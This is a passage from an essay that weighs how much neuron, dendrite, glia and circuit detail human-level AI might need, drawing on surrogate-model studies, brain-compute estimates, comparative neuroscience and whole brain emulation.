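Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, used that data to test a surrogate that works more like a cell. It has a handful of memory units, and each holds a number that fades over time. At every time step of length Δt, a memory unit keeps a fraction

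κ = exp(−Δt/τ)

of its old value and adds an update. With τ = 25 milliseconds, for example, 37 per cent of a value is left after 25 milliseconds. A small network with one hidden layer computes the updates from the current inputs and the existing memories. In a second version, the surrogate first adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite and passes only these totals to the small network.

| Surrogate model | Adjustable parameters needed for an AUC of about 0.991 |
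|---|---|
| Temporally convolutional network | about 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | 53,000 |
| The same, with inputs grouped by branch | 8,104 |

All four surrogates copy the same simulated cell to the same standard, but the largest needs about 1,200 times as many parameters as the smallest. The convolutional network is so large partly because it has no memory and must compute the cell's state from the raw record of inputs at every millisecond. In a real cell, the voltage and ion concentrations already carry that information forward. Grouping the inputs helps because they add up almost linearly within a branch. When Spieler and colleagues grouped synapses that weren't neighbours, predictions got worse.

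The simulated cell has 1,278 inputs, so a point neuron with one weight per input and a bias would have 1,279 parameters. At 8,104 parameters, the cell is about six times as complicated as a point neuron, not almost 8,000 times as the convolutional network suggested. The depth of seven layers reflects the properties of convolutional networks as much as those of neurons. Even 8,104 parameters may be too many, since one variant with 5,329 also passed.

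But the cell was more complex than a point neuron. Accurate predictions required 10 to 20 memory units, and removing the hidden layer made the predictions significantly worse.

### How good a copy is good enough

The answer also depends on how a model's predictions are scored. If a cell spikes once a second, 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds are silent. A model that wrongly predicts a spike in 1 per cent of those silent milliseconds produces about ten false spikes for every real one, yet it can still have an AUC of 0.99.

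Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, encountered this problem with a simulated hippocampal pyramidal cell. They predicted the cell's spikes from the voltage at its cell body, with and without the contribution of sodium spikes in the dendrites. Including these dendritic spikes substantially improved the predictions according to other measures, but a score based on the same curve as the AUC did not distinguish the two cases.

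They also found that a simple surrogate with two layers could explain 96 per cent of the variation in the voltage below the firing threshold, and that deeper ones did no better. But much of the remaining error came from small bumps that sodium spikes in the dendrites cause at the cell body, and these had a disproportionate effect on exactly when the cell fired. A simple surrogate may therefore be good enough if an ability depends on how often neurons fire, but inadequate if it depends on timing to the millisecond. Whether general intelligence depends on such precise timing is an open question, though artificial networks without spikes can already do many things.

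All of these surrogates copy simulations rather than living cells, so they can't reveal anything the simulations leave out. The rat simulation, for instance, leaves out learning because its synapses never change. A simulation could also overstate a neuron's complexity by responding reliably to small differences that noise would mask in a real cell. The random inputs in these experiments may also activate the dendrites quite differently from the inputs in a working brain.

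Shapira and colleagues describe an experiment that used deep networks to copy simulated human and rat pyramidal cells from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. At every network depth, the copy of the human cell was less accurate than the copy of the rat cell. Another simulation suggested that about 25 independent NMDA spikes can occur at once in a human cell, compared with 14 in a rat cell. Comparing the networks' accuracy across species is more trustworthy than counting the layers needed to copy a cell, since a poor choice of network should affect both species. But this comparison doesn't show that the extra complexity makes people more intelligent, and people also have far more cortical neurons than rats.

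Dendrites might matter most for learning, which none of these surrogates measures. Hu and colleagues describe models in which sensory input arrives at the dendrites near the cell body while feedback arrives at the apical dendrite, the long branch that reaches towards the surface of the cortex. Each neuron could use a mismatch between the two to adjust its own synapses. Most neuroscientists doubt that a brain can send precise error signals back through every layer, but this method might let it approximate backpropagation without them. If so, brains may need their dendrites to learn well. Engineers already have backpropagation, so they would need dendrites only if the dendritic method could learn something that backpropagation can't, or learn it much more efficiently.

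### Whether complex units make better networks

An engineer with a fixed number of parameters can spend them on many simple units or on fewer complicated ones. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, compared the two directly. Their dendritic unit has K branches, and its output is

h = σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + σ(w_K·x + b_K).

Each branch is a point neuron with its own list of weights w, but the unit outputs only the sum of its branches' outputs.

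Wu and colleagues kept the number of weights equal to make the comparison fair. A layer of eight point neurons with eight inputs each has 8 × 8 = 64 weights, and so does a layer of four dendritic units with four inputs and four branches each (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). They replaced the units in ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, with dendritic units and trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With 4, 16 and 64 branches per unit, the network had a half, a quarter and an eighth as many units as the original.

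The dendritic networks performed about as well as the original as long as they had at least a quarter as many units. The same was true after the researchers removed 85 per cent of the weights, and they found similar results in transformers (the architecture behind language models) and speech networks. So the branches added little or no learning capacity. But each layer had far fewer numbers to pass on, and moving numbers uses a lot of energy. Fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. A brain with fewer units would also need much less long-distance wiring. This suggests that dendrites may be more important for keeping a brain small and energy-efficient than for making it intelligent.

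Chavlis and Poirazi (2024) had reached a more favourable conclusion in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*. Their dendritic networks beat ordinary ones on several image-classification tasks with significantly fewer parameters. They were also less prone to overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training examples and so doing worse on new ones. Panayiota Poirazi is an author of both papers, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

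Wu and colleagues attribute the earlier networks' advantage to how those networks were wired. Each dendrite in them sampled only some of the inputs, as real dendrites do, and the experiments didn't separate the effect of this sparse wiring from the effect of the dendrites' nonlinear response. When Wu and colleagues held the wiring constant, the nonlinear response made little difference. The advantage probably came mostly from the sparse wiring, and an engineer can wire point neurons sparsely too.

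*Avoiding Catastrophe* raises a similar question. Its networks with dendrites far outperformed an ordinary three-layer network with 500,000 more parameters at learning several tasks together. Training the ordinary network on one task interfered with what it had learned about the others, and the paper argues that adding units can't fix this. But the dendritic networks also kept most of their units inactive at any moment, which could reduce interference by itself, and a plain three-layer network is a weak baseline.

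Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, found a clearer benefit from complex units. They connected many Expressive Leaky Memory neurons into a network and divided a fixed budget of parameters P according to

P = N × (kₑ + k_c),

where N is the number of units, kₑ the number of parameters inside each unit and k_c the number each spends on connections. One task was to add two spoken digits, given to the network as spikes from an artificial ear. The other was to predict the next character in text from Wikipedia.

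Adding units improved performance, and so did making each unit more complex. When the budget was fixed, the best networks used units of intermediate complexity. On the Wikipedia text, the best network had 512 units with 15 memory units each. With four times the budget, the best network had both more units (1,024) and more complex ones (25 memory units each).

The researchers explain this with a formula for how much useful information a layer carries:

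I = ½ Σ log₂(1 + s × i^(−β)), summed over units i = 1 to N.

Here s is the clarity of each unit's signal relative to its errors, and β is how strongly the units duplicate one another. Adding units adds terms to the sum, but each term is smaller than the one before. Making the units more complex raises s in every term, but with diminishing returns, because of the logarithm and because s eventually reaches a ceiling. The best network balances the number of units against their complexity. With four fitted constants, the formula reproduced the shapes of the measured curves well.

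Wu and colleagues' dendritic unit only regroups a set of point neurons, so it unsurprisingly learns about as much as they do separately. Each unit in the 2026 network has several memories that fade at different rates, which a point neuron lacks, and both of the network's tasks depend on remembering earlier inputs. The two results are compatible if internal memory is what justifies a unit's added complexity.

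However, the later experiments compare memory neurons only with other memory neurons, so they don't show that such networks outperform the designs behind today's AI. Spieler and colleagues also found signs of the same trade-off in transformers, between the number of attention heads and the size of each one. An attention head, which selects which earlier parts of a text to draw on, is far more complicated than a point neuron. Engineers may therefore already be using units of intermediate complexity that they developed without copying dendrites.

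### Predicting neurons from other neurons

Another approach skips the inside of the cell and asks how well the activity of real neurons can be predicted from recordings of other neurons. The physicist Christopher Lynn did this in a paper that Nature Physics published in May 2026. For each neuron, Lynn measured how its activity depended on each of a set of other neurons, taken one at a time. He then looked for the model that matches all of these simple dependencies and is otherwise as random as possible. That model turns out to be

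P(neuron is active) = σ(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. This is the formula for a point neuron.

Using relatively few recorded cells, the formula accounted for more than 90 per cent of the uncertainty about a neuron's activity in recordings from mice and 62 per cent in the roundworm *C. elegans*, according to Dehghani's summary in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026). Lynn says in Scientific Frontline's *Behold the neuron, a complicated cell with a simple mission* (2026) that he had expected a much more even split between types of dependence.

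Lynn's study and the work on dendrites measure different things, so their results are compatible. Lynn's xᵢ are other recorded neurons, which may not have any synapse onto the neuron in question. Suppose two neighbouring cells receive the same inputs and each computes an exclusive or. Someone who records only those two cells can predict one from the other with a single positive weight, and will see no sign of the exclusive or. Safaai and Sabatini (2026) ask what the success of such a model reveals about the computation inside the neuron.

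Dehghani gives an example in which the answer is very little. An imaginary neuron has two branches with three synapses each, and it fires with probability

P = 0.06 + 0.40 × (x₁x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆).

Each branch of the neuron contributes to the output only if all three of its synapses are active. A model that adds up separate effects captures 55 per cent of the available information about the output when it has data from every synapse. It captures 81 per cent with one measurement per branch, and 99 per cent with a single measurement for the whole cell. The same neuron looks simpler in the coarser measurements because they omit most of the evidence of how it works.

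These percentages are shares of the information the measurements still contain, whereas Lynn's are shares of all the uncertainty about the neuron, so these don't explain away Lynn's result. If simple dependencies account for 90 per cent of the total, at most a tenth is left for complicated dependencies on the same recorded cells. Lynn's finding supports describing the activity of a large population of neurons without modelling dendrites. It is weaker evidence about what a neuron does with its synapses. Such scores are also hard to interpret, because the lower figure for the worm might mean that worm neurons do something more complicated than mouse neurons, or that the recordings miss more of what drives them.

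### What the choice of model costs

Forecasters have often tried to estimate how much computing power is needed to match the brain, and the choice of neuron model can change the answer by a factor of millions. The usual unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

Take 86 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, and suppose that each synapse receives one spike a second. If a point neuron needs one addition per incoming spike, it costs 7,000 FLOP per second. The surrogate models instead update every millisecond, and at each update they need roughly two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per parameter. For the model with 8,104 parameters, that comes to

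8,104 × 2 × 1,000 ≈ 16 million FLOP per second for each neuron.

| Model of each neuron | FLOP per second, one neuron | FLOP per second, whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Point neuron, computed only when a spike arrives | 7,000 | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Point neuron, computed every millisecond | 14 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Surrogate with 8,104 parameters | 16 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Surrogate with 10 million parameters | 20 billion | 1.7 × 10²¹ |

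The small surrogate needs about 2,000 times as much computation as the least demanding point neuron, but almost all of the difference comes from updating every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. A point neuron that updates as often needs nearly the same amount. Modeling dendrites therefore adds very little computation if the small surrogate is the right one, but multiplies the total by more than a thousand if the large one is.

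These figures are only illustrative. They treat every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, although most of the brain's neurons are the cerebellum's granule cells, which have only a few inputs each. Counting only the cortex's 16 billion neurons would divide every total by about five.

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the most thorough attempt at such an estimate. He found a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹. The estimate based on the point neuron that needs the least compute falls within this range. The estimate based on the small surrogate is about 14 times the top of the range, and the one based on the large surrogate is slightly above 10²¹.

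Carlsmith mentions a graphics chip, the V100, that cost about $10,000 when he wrote and performed around 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that rate, the model in the table that needs the least computation would take 6 chips and the small surrogate 14,000. The large surrogate would take 17 million, which would cost roughly $170 billion. These figures assume, as Carlsmith's estimates do, that memory and data movement never slow the chips down.

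Carlsmith's range depends on leaving out most of what happens inside a cell. He argues that an internal process can affect how well a brain performs a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore omit everything else. This reasoning is similar to Hanson's argument about decoupling.

He then considers details that might still increase the computation required. Synapses are unreliable and often release no neurotransmitter when a spike arrives, but a computer can imitate this with random numbers, using little computation. The current at a synapse also rises and fades over time, and one earlier estimate allowed 40 FLOP per spike for this. Two of the experts thought that modellers could summarise it easily or leave it out. Carlsmith thinks neuromodulators and glia may be important for performing tasks but shouldn't need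 anything like as much computation as ordinary signalling and learning.

That last claim is about how much computation a detail adds once someone knows how to model it. The detail may still matter, and finding the right model could be much harder than running it. Other estimates include different amounts of detail. Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations for each spike at a synapse to cover interactions in the dendrites, which gave an upper bound of 10¹⁹ calculations per second. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's figures for emulating a brain range from 10¹⁵, for a model of whole populations of neurons, to 10⁴³, for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules.

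None of these estimates is the least computing power that an AGI could need. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. You can work out how many bricks would be enough to replace the steel, but a better design might need far fewer. The brain's figure would be closer to a minimum if evolution had already found nearly the most efficient way to do some demanding task. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected this to be true of at least some tasks, but Carlsmith didn't investigate it.

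## Evidence from living brains that vary, differ or are damaged

Estimates like Carlsmith's depend on which details of the brain a model can leave out. We can check this by studying living brains, because their details vary naturally. Brains differ between animals of the same species and differ much more between species, and some people lose large parts of their brains.

An engineer can learn more from cases where an ability survives a change to some detail of the brain than from cases where the ability is lost. If the ability survives, it didn't need the detail in exactly that form, and a machine presumably doesn't either. If the ability is lost, the brain needed the detail, but another system might not.

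When an ability survives brain damage, it can still be misleading to conclude that the ability doesn't need what was lost. Another part of the brain may have taken over the job, in which case the ability needs either the original part or a substitute. And a brain that copes with less of something may still need some of it.

### One rhythm from many circuits

Researchers know the wiring of the stomatogastric ganglion, whose rhythm Byrnes compared to a line of Python, and can easily record its output. One of its rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, works the part of the stomach that filters food. Three groups of cells fire in turn, and in lobsters the cycle takes about one and a half seconds. Each cycle begins when pacemaker cells fire a burst that silences two groups of follower cells. As this inhibition wears off, the followers rebound and fire their own bursts. The inhibition arrives through fast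 and slow synapses, and a follower that receives mostly slow inhibition tends to fire later.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version of this circuit to find out how precisely its parts have to be set. It had one model neuron for each group of cells, and seven synapses. They used five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, ranging from zero to the strongest that could make any difference. This gave 150 combinations of neurons and 135,000 combinations of synapses:

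150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits.

In 20 per cent of the model circuits, the neurons fired in the right order. A stricter test compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 real lobsters. The 452,516 circuits that passed (2.2 per cent of the total) varied widely. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The exception was the synapse from one follower neuron to the other, which was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters.

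Biologists call this degeneracy, meaning that different combinations of parts produce the same function. The parts still matter, since nearly 98 per cent of the circuits failed the strict test. Suppose a circuit works whenever two of its properties, a and b, multiply to 12. It works with a = 3 and b = 4, and also with a = 2 and b = 6, so neither property needs a particular value. But changing only one of them will break the circuit. An experimenter who changes one property of a lobster's circuit at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that each one has to be exactly right.

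Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can show how animals build their circuits. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that real circuits differ two- to sixfold in many of the properties that matter, whereas the working models covered a hundredfold range. Marder also describes exposing crabs' circuits to changes in temperature, acidity and other conditions. All the circuits coped well with large changes, but the most extreme conditions made the rhythm crash and revealed differences between circuits that had performed alike in ordinary conditions.

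The simulated neurons in Prinz and colleagues' study all have realistic ion channels, so the study can't show whether the rhythm needs ion channels. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes small networks of much simpler units, without ion channels, that also produce the rhythm. Across these networks, seven of the 15 parameters ranged over more than 94 per cent of their permitted values.

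### Thinking without a six-layered cortex

Most of the human cortex is neocortex, a six-layered tissue that all mammals share in some form. Bird forebrains instead contain clusters of neurons without those layers, and a century ago anatomists took this as a sign that birds act mostly on reflex.

Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, gave eight young ravens 15 tasks that other researchers had designed for apes. For example, the birds had to choose the larger of two quantities, use a noise to find food, or follow a person's gaze. They did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on tasks involving quantities, causes and social skills, but not on spatial tasks. The sample was small, and the people who tested the ravens had also raised them by hand.

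Parrots did worse on a similar set of tasks. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a study of 37 parrots from four species, which often scored no better than chance. They did worse than chimpanzees on the physical tasks and about the same on the social ones. If birds that were often guessing can match chimpanzees, the social tasks may not measure much. The same species had done better in earlier experiments, so it is hard to say how parrots and apes compare overall. But if even one bird can do a task, the task doesn't require a six-layered cortex. Crows use tools, for example, and chickadees remember where they have hidden tens of thousands of seeds.

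Birds may manage this partly by packing in more neurons. Pika and colleagues note that the brains of parrots and songbirds (a group that includes ravens) have about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same size. This fits, but doesn't prove, the idea that the number of neurons matters more than their arrangement.

Researchers have argued for decades about whether birds and mammals inherited their thinking circuits from a common ancestor that lived about 320 million years ago. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that circuits in a part of the bird forebrain called the dorsal ventricular ridge resemble those of the neocortex, and concluded that both groups had inherited them. Luis Puelles later found that the two structures grow from different parts of the embryo, which suggested that they evolved separately.

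Three papers in Science in February 2025 compared the cells themselves. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues studied chicks, geckos and mice. In all three animals, input neurons receive sensory signals from the thalamus, a second group of neurons combines them, and output neurons send the result to other parts of the brain. The researchers injected embryos with a label that marks newly formed cells to work out when each group develops. In the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, the input neurons form first, while in the mouse other neurons form before them. The chick's circuit also grows from a region that in mammals mostly becomes the amygdala and areas for smell. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of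 the researchers, compares the two circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The circuits end up doing similar things, but embryos build them in very different ways.

Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles, while many of the excitatory types have diverged. Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, found much the same pattern in the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses. They also found that some excitatory neurons in birds still resemble those in the deep layers of the neocortex. These papers haven't quite settled the old argument. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in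 Vertebrate Animals* (2025), the neuroscientist Maria Tosches thinks they prove Puelles right, while Onur Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thinks they fit Karten's ideas better.

An engineer learns more from a feature that evolved twice than from one that both groups inherited. Birds and mammals may have the same inhibitory neurons simply because their ancestor had them and both groups kept them. If the three-station circuit evolved separately in each group, it is probably a good way for a vertebrate brain to process its senses. But the two groups share only a very general design, which takes signals in, combines them and sends out the result. Even the connections between the stations differ. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* notes that in birds the combining neurons send more feedback and some of the input neurons connect directly to the striatum.

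Octopuses are a more extreme example, since they solve puzzles and unscrew jars with brains that evolved separately and look nothing like ours. But their brains are still made of neurons, so we can't learn from comparing animals whether intelligence needs the features they all share. Birds and octopuses also don't write proofs or discuss politics, so the cortex's six layers could still help with those abilities, although computers can now do both without them.

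### People with missing parts of the brain

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one side of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. The child loses half of the field of view and fine control of one hand, but most of these children can walk and talk afterwards. In 2004 Margaret Pulsifer and colleagues reported on 71 children who had this operation. IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 children who had comparable scores from before and after. These results are limited evidence that intelligence can survive the loss of a hemisphere, because many of the children already had low scores, and their healthier hemisphere may have taken over many of the other's functions before the operation.

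Michael Granovetter and colleagues (2022) tested whether one hemisphere can do jobs that two normally share. In most adults, the left hemisphere is more important for recognising words and the right for recognising faces. Patients who had lost one hemisphere in childhood averaged over 80 per cent on tests of both, whichever hemisphere remained, though people with two hemispheres did better. Age seems to matter a great deal, since adults who lose the language areas on the left often never fully recover their speech.

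These results fit Byrnes's view that the cortex learns most of what it does, since a young cortex can evidently learn the same skill in an unusual place. But they provide very little evidence about how much microcircuits or dendrites matter, because the remaining hemisphere has the same types of neuron, with the same branches and chemicals, as the one the surgeon took out. A person can get by with about half the usual amount of cortex, but these cases don't test whether they could get by with simpler neurons.

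A few people are born without a cerebellum, which has its own type of circuit and normally holds about four-fifths of the brain's neurons. In 2015 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman with this condition. She did not speak clearly until she was six or walk unaided until she was seven, and she was still unsteady on her feet. Yet she could hold a conversation, and she was married with a daughter. Other people with the condition have much more serious disabilities, so her case shows only what is possible. It is good evidence that language can develop without the cerebellum's circuitry, though apparently more slowly.

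Losing a much smaller part of the brain can do more harm. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing much of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. Molaison still scored above average on intelligence tests, but for the remaining 55 years of his life he could form almost no new lasting memories of events. His brain needed its hippocampus to form them, but a computer can do the simplest form of this task without one, by keeping a record of events in a file. Whether a file is a good enough substitute depends on how well the system can find and use what it has stored.

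### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Some of Prinz and colleagues' 20 million circuits also had identical synapses but behaved very differently. With one set of synaptic strengths, changing only the neurons could produce a normal rhythm, an irregular one, one in the wrong order, or none. Even a perfect map of the synapses would not have been enough to predict how such a circuit would behave.

Biologists have had a wiring diagram for the roundworm *C. elegans* since the 1980s. It helped them find the cells behind many of the worm's behaviours, but it was a poor guide to which connections matter. For example, a worm speeds forward when something touches its tail. The neurons that sense the touch make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron. Researchers killed cells with a laser to see which ones the response needed. Only one of the 11 classes proved essential, and it accounts for four of the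 31 synapses.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how signals travel through the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds, they aimed light at a single neuron for up to half a second and recorded which others responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs passed their strict test for a reliable response.

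The map was of some use, since directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other, but many directly connected pairs showed no response. Randi and colleagues used the map to build a simulation that also included indirect routes, and compared its predictions with the measured responses. They scored the match with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every pair the average response. The simulation scored below 0. The match improved when they adjusted each connection's strength, and whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, to fit the measurements, but it was still poor.

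Part of the reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. A neuron called RID has few outgoing connections, all weak, yet many neurons responded when the researchers stimulated it. In mutant worms that can't release these chemicals normally, three of the strongest responses became much weaker or disappeared. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way. They doubt that such signals would act as quickly in a larger brain or reach as much of it. They had also immobilised the worms, which even when free moved at less than a quarter of the normal speed.

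All this makes it harder to copy a worm from its wiring, but not necessarily harder to build something that does what a worm does. A programmer can represent a drifting chemical as one more connection between two neurons, perhaps a slow one. Randi and colleagues did something similar when they simulated the worm's activity from the responses they had measured. This worked much better than simulating it from the anatomy.

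Wiring diagrams have had more success in flies. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes how researchers used a wiring diagram to predict that eight particular neurons would influence the fly's escape response, and experiments confirmed the prediction. In *Building a connectome constrained model of the fruit fly visual system*, Turaga reports that a model of motion vision built from connectivity made predictions that agreed with recordings from 26 studies. A wiring diagram may be more useful when the researcher already knows what the circuit is for.

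### Chemicals that change what a circuit does

Neuromodulators can give the same wiring several uses. In the stomatogastric ganglion, they affect every neuron and every synapse. Some connections do nothing until the right chemical arrives, and some neurons switch from steady firing to bursts. Around dawn, cells in the retina release dopamine, which switches its circuits from sensitive but blurry night vision to sharper day vision. *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network* (Diao, Elliott and colleagues, 2017) traces how a series of such chemicals takes a young fruit fly through the movements that shed its old outer covering, with different layers of the network responding to each chemical.

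These animals couldn't survive without their neuromodulators. An engineer, though, can get a similar effect by adding one term to the formula for an artificial neuron:

h = σ(Σ mᵢwᵢxᵢ + b)

Here mᵢ depends on a signal that many units share. Setting mᵢ to 0 silences a connection, and setting it to 1 restores the connection. Any system that has to act differently when its circumstances change, as a general intelligence surely must, needs some way to change how it responds to the same input, but it doesn't need dopamine to do this.

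The formula is much simpler than the biology. In the brain, dozens of chemicals can act at once, over seconds or hours, on cells that each respond differently. But nobody has shown that a general intelligence needs so many separate signals, and many may serve only motives such as hunger.

### Astrocytes that count failures

The clearest evidence that glia can compute comes from young zebrafish. In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues held fish in place and showed them images that moved whenever they tried to swim, so that they seemed to move forward. Then the researchers switched off this feedback. The fish kept trying for tens of seconds, gave up for about as long, and started again.

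Mu and colleagues found that some neurons responded specifically to failed attempts by releasing the neuromodulator norepinephrine. The norepinephrine raised the calcium level inside nearby astrocytes, a common type of glial cell, a little more with each failure, until the astrocytes shut down swimming. Destroying astrocytes made the fish less inclined to give up, and activating them artificially made the fish stop swimming.

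The 2025 follow-ups, published together in Science, described more of the chemistry. Alex Chen and colleagues showed that the fish's astrocytes release ATP, which turns into adenosine outside the cell. The adenosine then acts on neurons that suppress swimming. Katheryn Lefton and colleagues found a similar process in slices of mouse brain. Norepinephrine normally weakens certain synapses there, but it had no effect on them when the astrocytes lacked its receptor. Removing the receptor from the neurons did not prevent the weakening. In fruit flies, Kevin Guttenplan and colleagues found that a chemical related to norepinephrine determines whether astrocytes respond to other neurotransmitters.

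This goes well beyond feeding neurons and clearing up after them, and a simulation of the fish that left out its astrocytes would get its behaviour wrong. But we can write down what they do. Let c be the calcium level, and let f be 1 after a failed attempt and 0 otherwise:

c ← κc + f, and stop swimming when c > θ.

If κ = 0.9 and θ = 5, values chosen only for illustration, the fish would give up after seven failures in a row. A program could do this with one stored number, and neurons could probably do it too. The zebrafish evidence therefore supports Byrnes's guess that glia do useful computing that something else could do instead. However, this is a single behaviour, and it is unusually easy to describe.

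In 2013 Xiaoning Han and colleagues injected newborn mice with human cells that grow into glia. Many of these became astrocytes, which are much larger in humans than in mice. As adults, the mice learned a maze and several other tasks faster than mice that had received mouse cells, and their synapses strengthened more easily. The type of astrocyte can evidently affect how quickly a brain learns, which matters most to people who define intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The experiment doesn't show whether the human cells compute something that mouse cells can't. If they only make synapses easier to strengthen, the closest equivalent in an artificial network may be a higher learning rate, which engineers can already choose, though a network learns worse if they set it too high.

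## Simulations built from wiring diagrams and cell measurements

Researchers who simulate a brain can choose which biological details to include and then see what the simulation can do. The most ambitious version is whole brain emulation, which would copy a particular brain's neurons and connections into software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a roadmap for it, drawing on a 2007 workshop in Oxford.

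### Copying without explaining

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that people could emulate a brain without knowing how it produces intelligence. They would need a database of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. If thinking depends on rhythms across many neurons, for example, a correct simulation of the neurons would produce those rhythms even if the programmers did not know what they were for. The programmers would still need some understanding of the brain to decide which data to collect.

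The plan depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Physicists can predict how a laser behaves without following each atom, because its large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on those details. They can't do this for a turbulent fluid. If brains are like lasers in this respect, as Hanson's argument about decoupling implies, modellers can ignore everything below some level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

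They list eleven levels of detail at which a brain might be simulated. The table gives five of them, with the computing power needed to simulate a human brain in real time and the range of years in which they expected $1 million to buy it. The earlier year in each range is based on how quickly computing had been getting cheaper for supercomputers, and the later year on the slower trend for ordinary computers.

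| Level | What the simulation includes | FLOP per second | Affordable for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Single neurons, their spikes and changing synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Ion channels, and voltages in each part of a cell | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
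| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

In an informal poll, most people at the workshop thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic, and two thought early emulations might need protein details. These were guesses by people interested enough in emulation to attend, but the spread is still informative because each step from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the computing power needed by at least a thousand.

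Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish an emulation of an individual, which keeps that person's memories and skills, from a "species generic" one, which can behave and learn in all the ways people typically can. A species generic emulation would be an AGI under most definitions.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop, later said that the document wasn't really a roadmap. In MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he complained that it concentrates on scanning the brain's structure and doesn't tackle system identification, which means working out what rule an unknown component follows. A scan can show a synapse's location and size, but the modeller also has to know how the cell will respond to a signal.

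### Byrnes's objection

Steve Byrnes expects this problem to stop anyone from copying a brain without understanding it. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes (2023) describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that release the hormone oxytocin. While a mother nurses, these neurons fire together every few minutes, and each pulse of oxytocin makes her milk flow. A programmer who knows this can write a rule that produces a pulse every few minutes during suckling, but neuroscientists took decades to reproduce the pulses from the properties of the individual cells. Their successful model, from 2008, had to include chemicals that the neurons release from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.

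Those researchers knew what behaviour they were trying to reproduce. Someone copying a brain blindly would not know what most of its circuits were supposed to do, so they could not tell whether a simulated circuit was missing something, let alone what.

Byrnes also gives the example of an animal that feels sick a few hours after tasting something new and avoids that taste from then on. Neurons in its cortex keep a chemical trace of the taste for up to eight hours, so an experimenter who assumed that these neurons respond only to the last few seconds of input might be unable to make sense of the data.

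Modelling each type of cell, as Hanson suggests, saves effort only if a brain has far fewer types of component than types of circuit. Byrnes suspects the two numbers are similar, because neurons are stranger and more varied than people assume, and because 20,000 genes that also have to build the rest of the body can't specify more than a few thousand distinct circuits. If the numbers are similar, copying a brain may be no easier than understanding it.

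This is a strong objection to copying a whole person. It is weaker against copying only what general intelligence requires, because cell variety is greatest in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where some cells serve functions an AGI doesn't need, such as milk production. Byrnes would like to be wrong, because a copy that nobody understood would be hard to modify into something dangerous.

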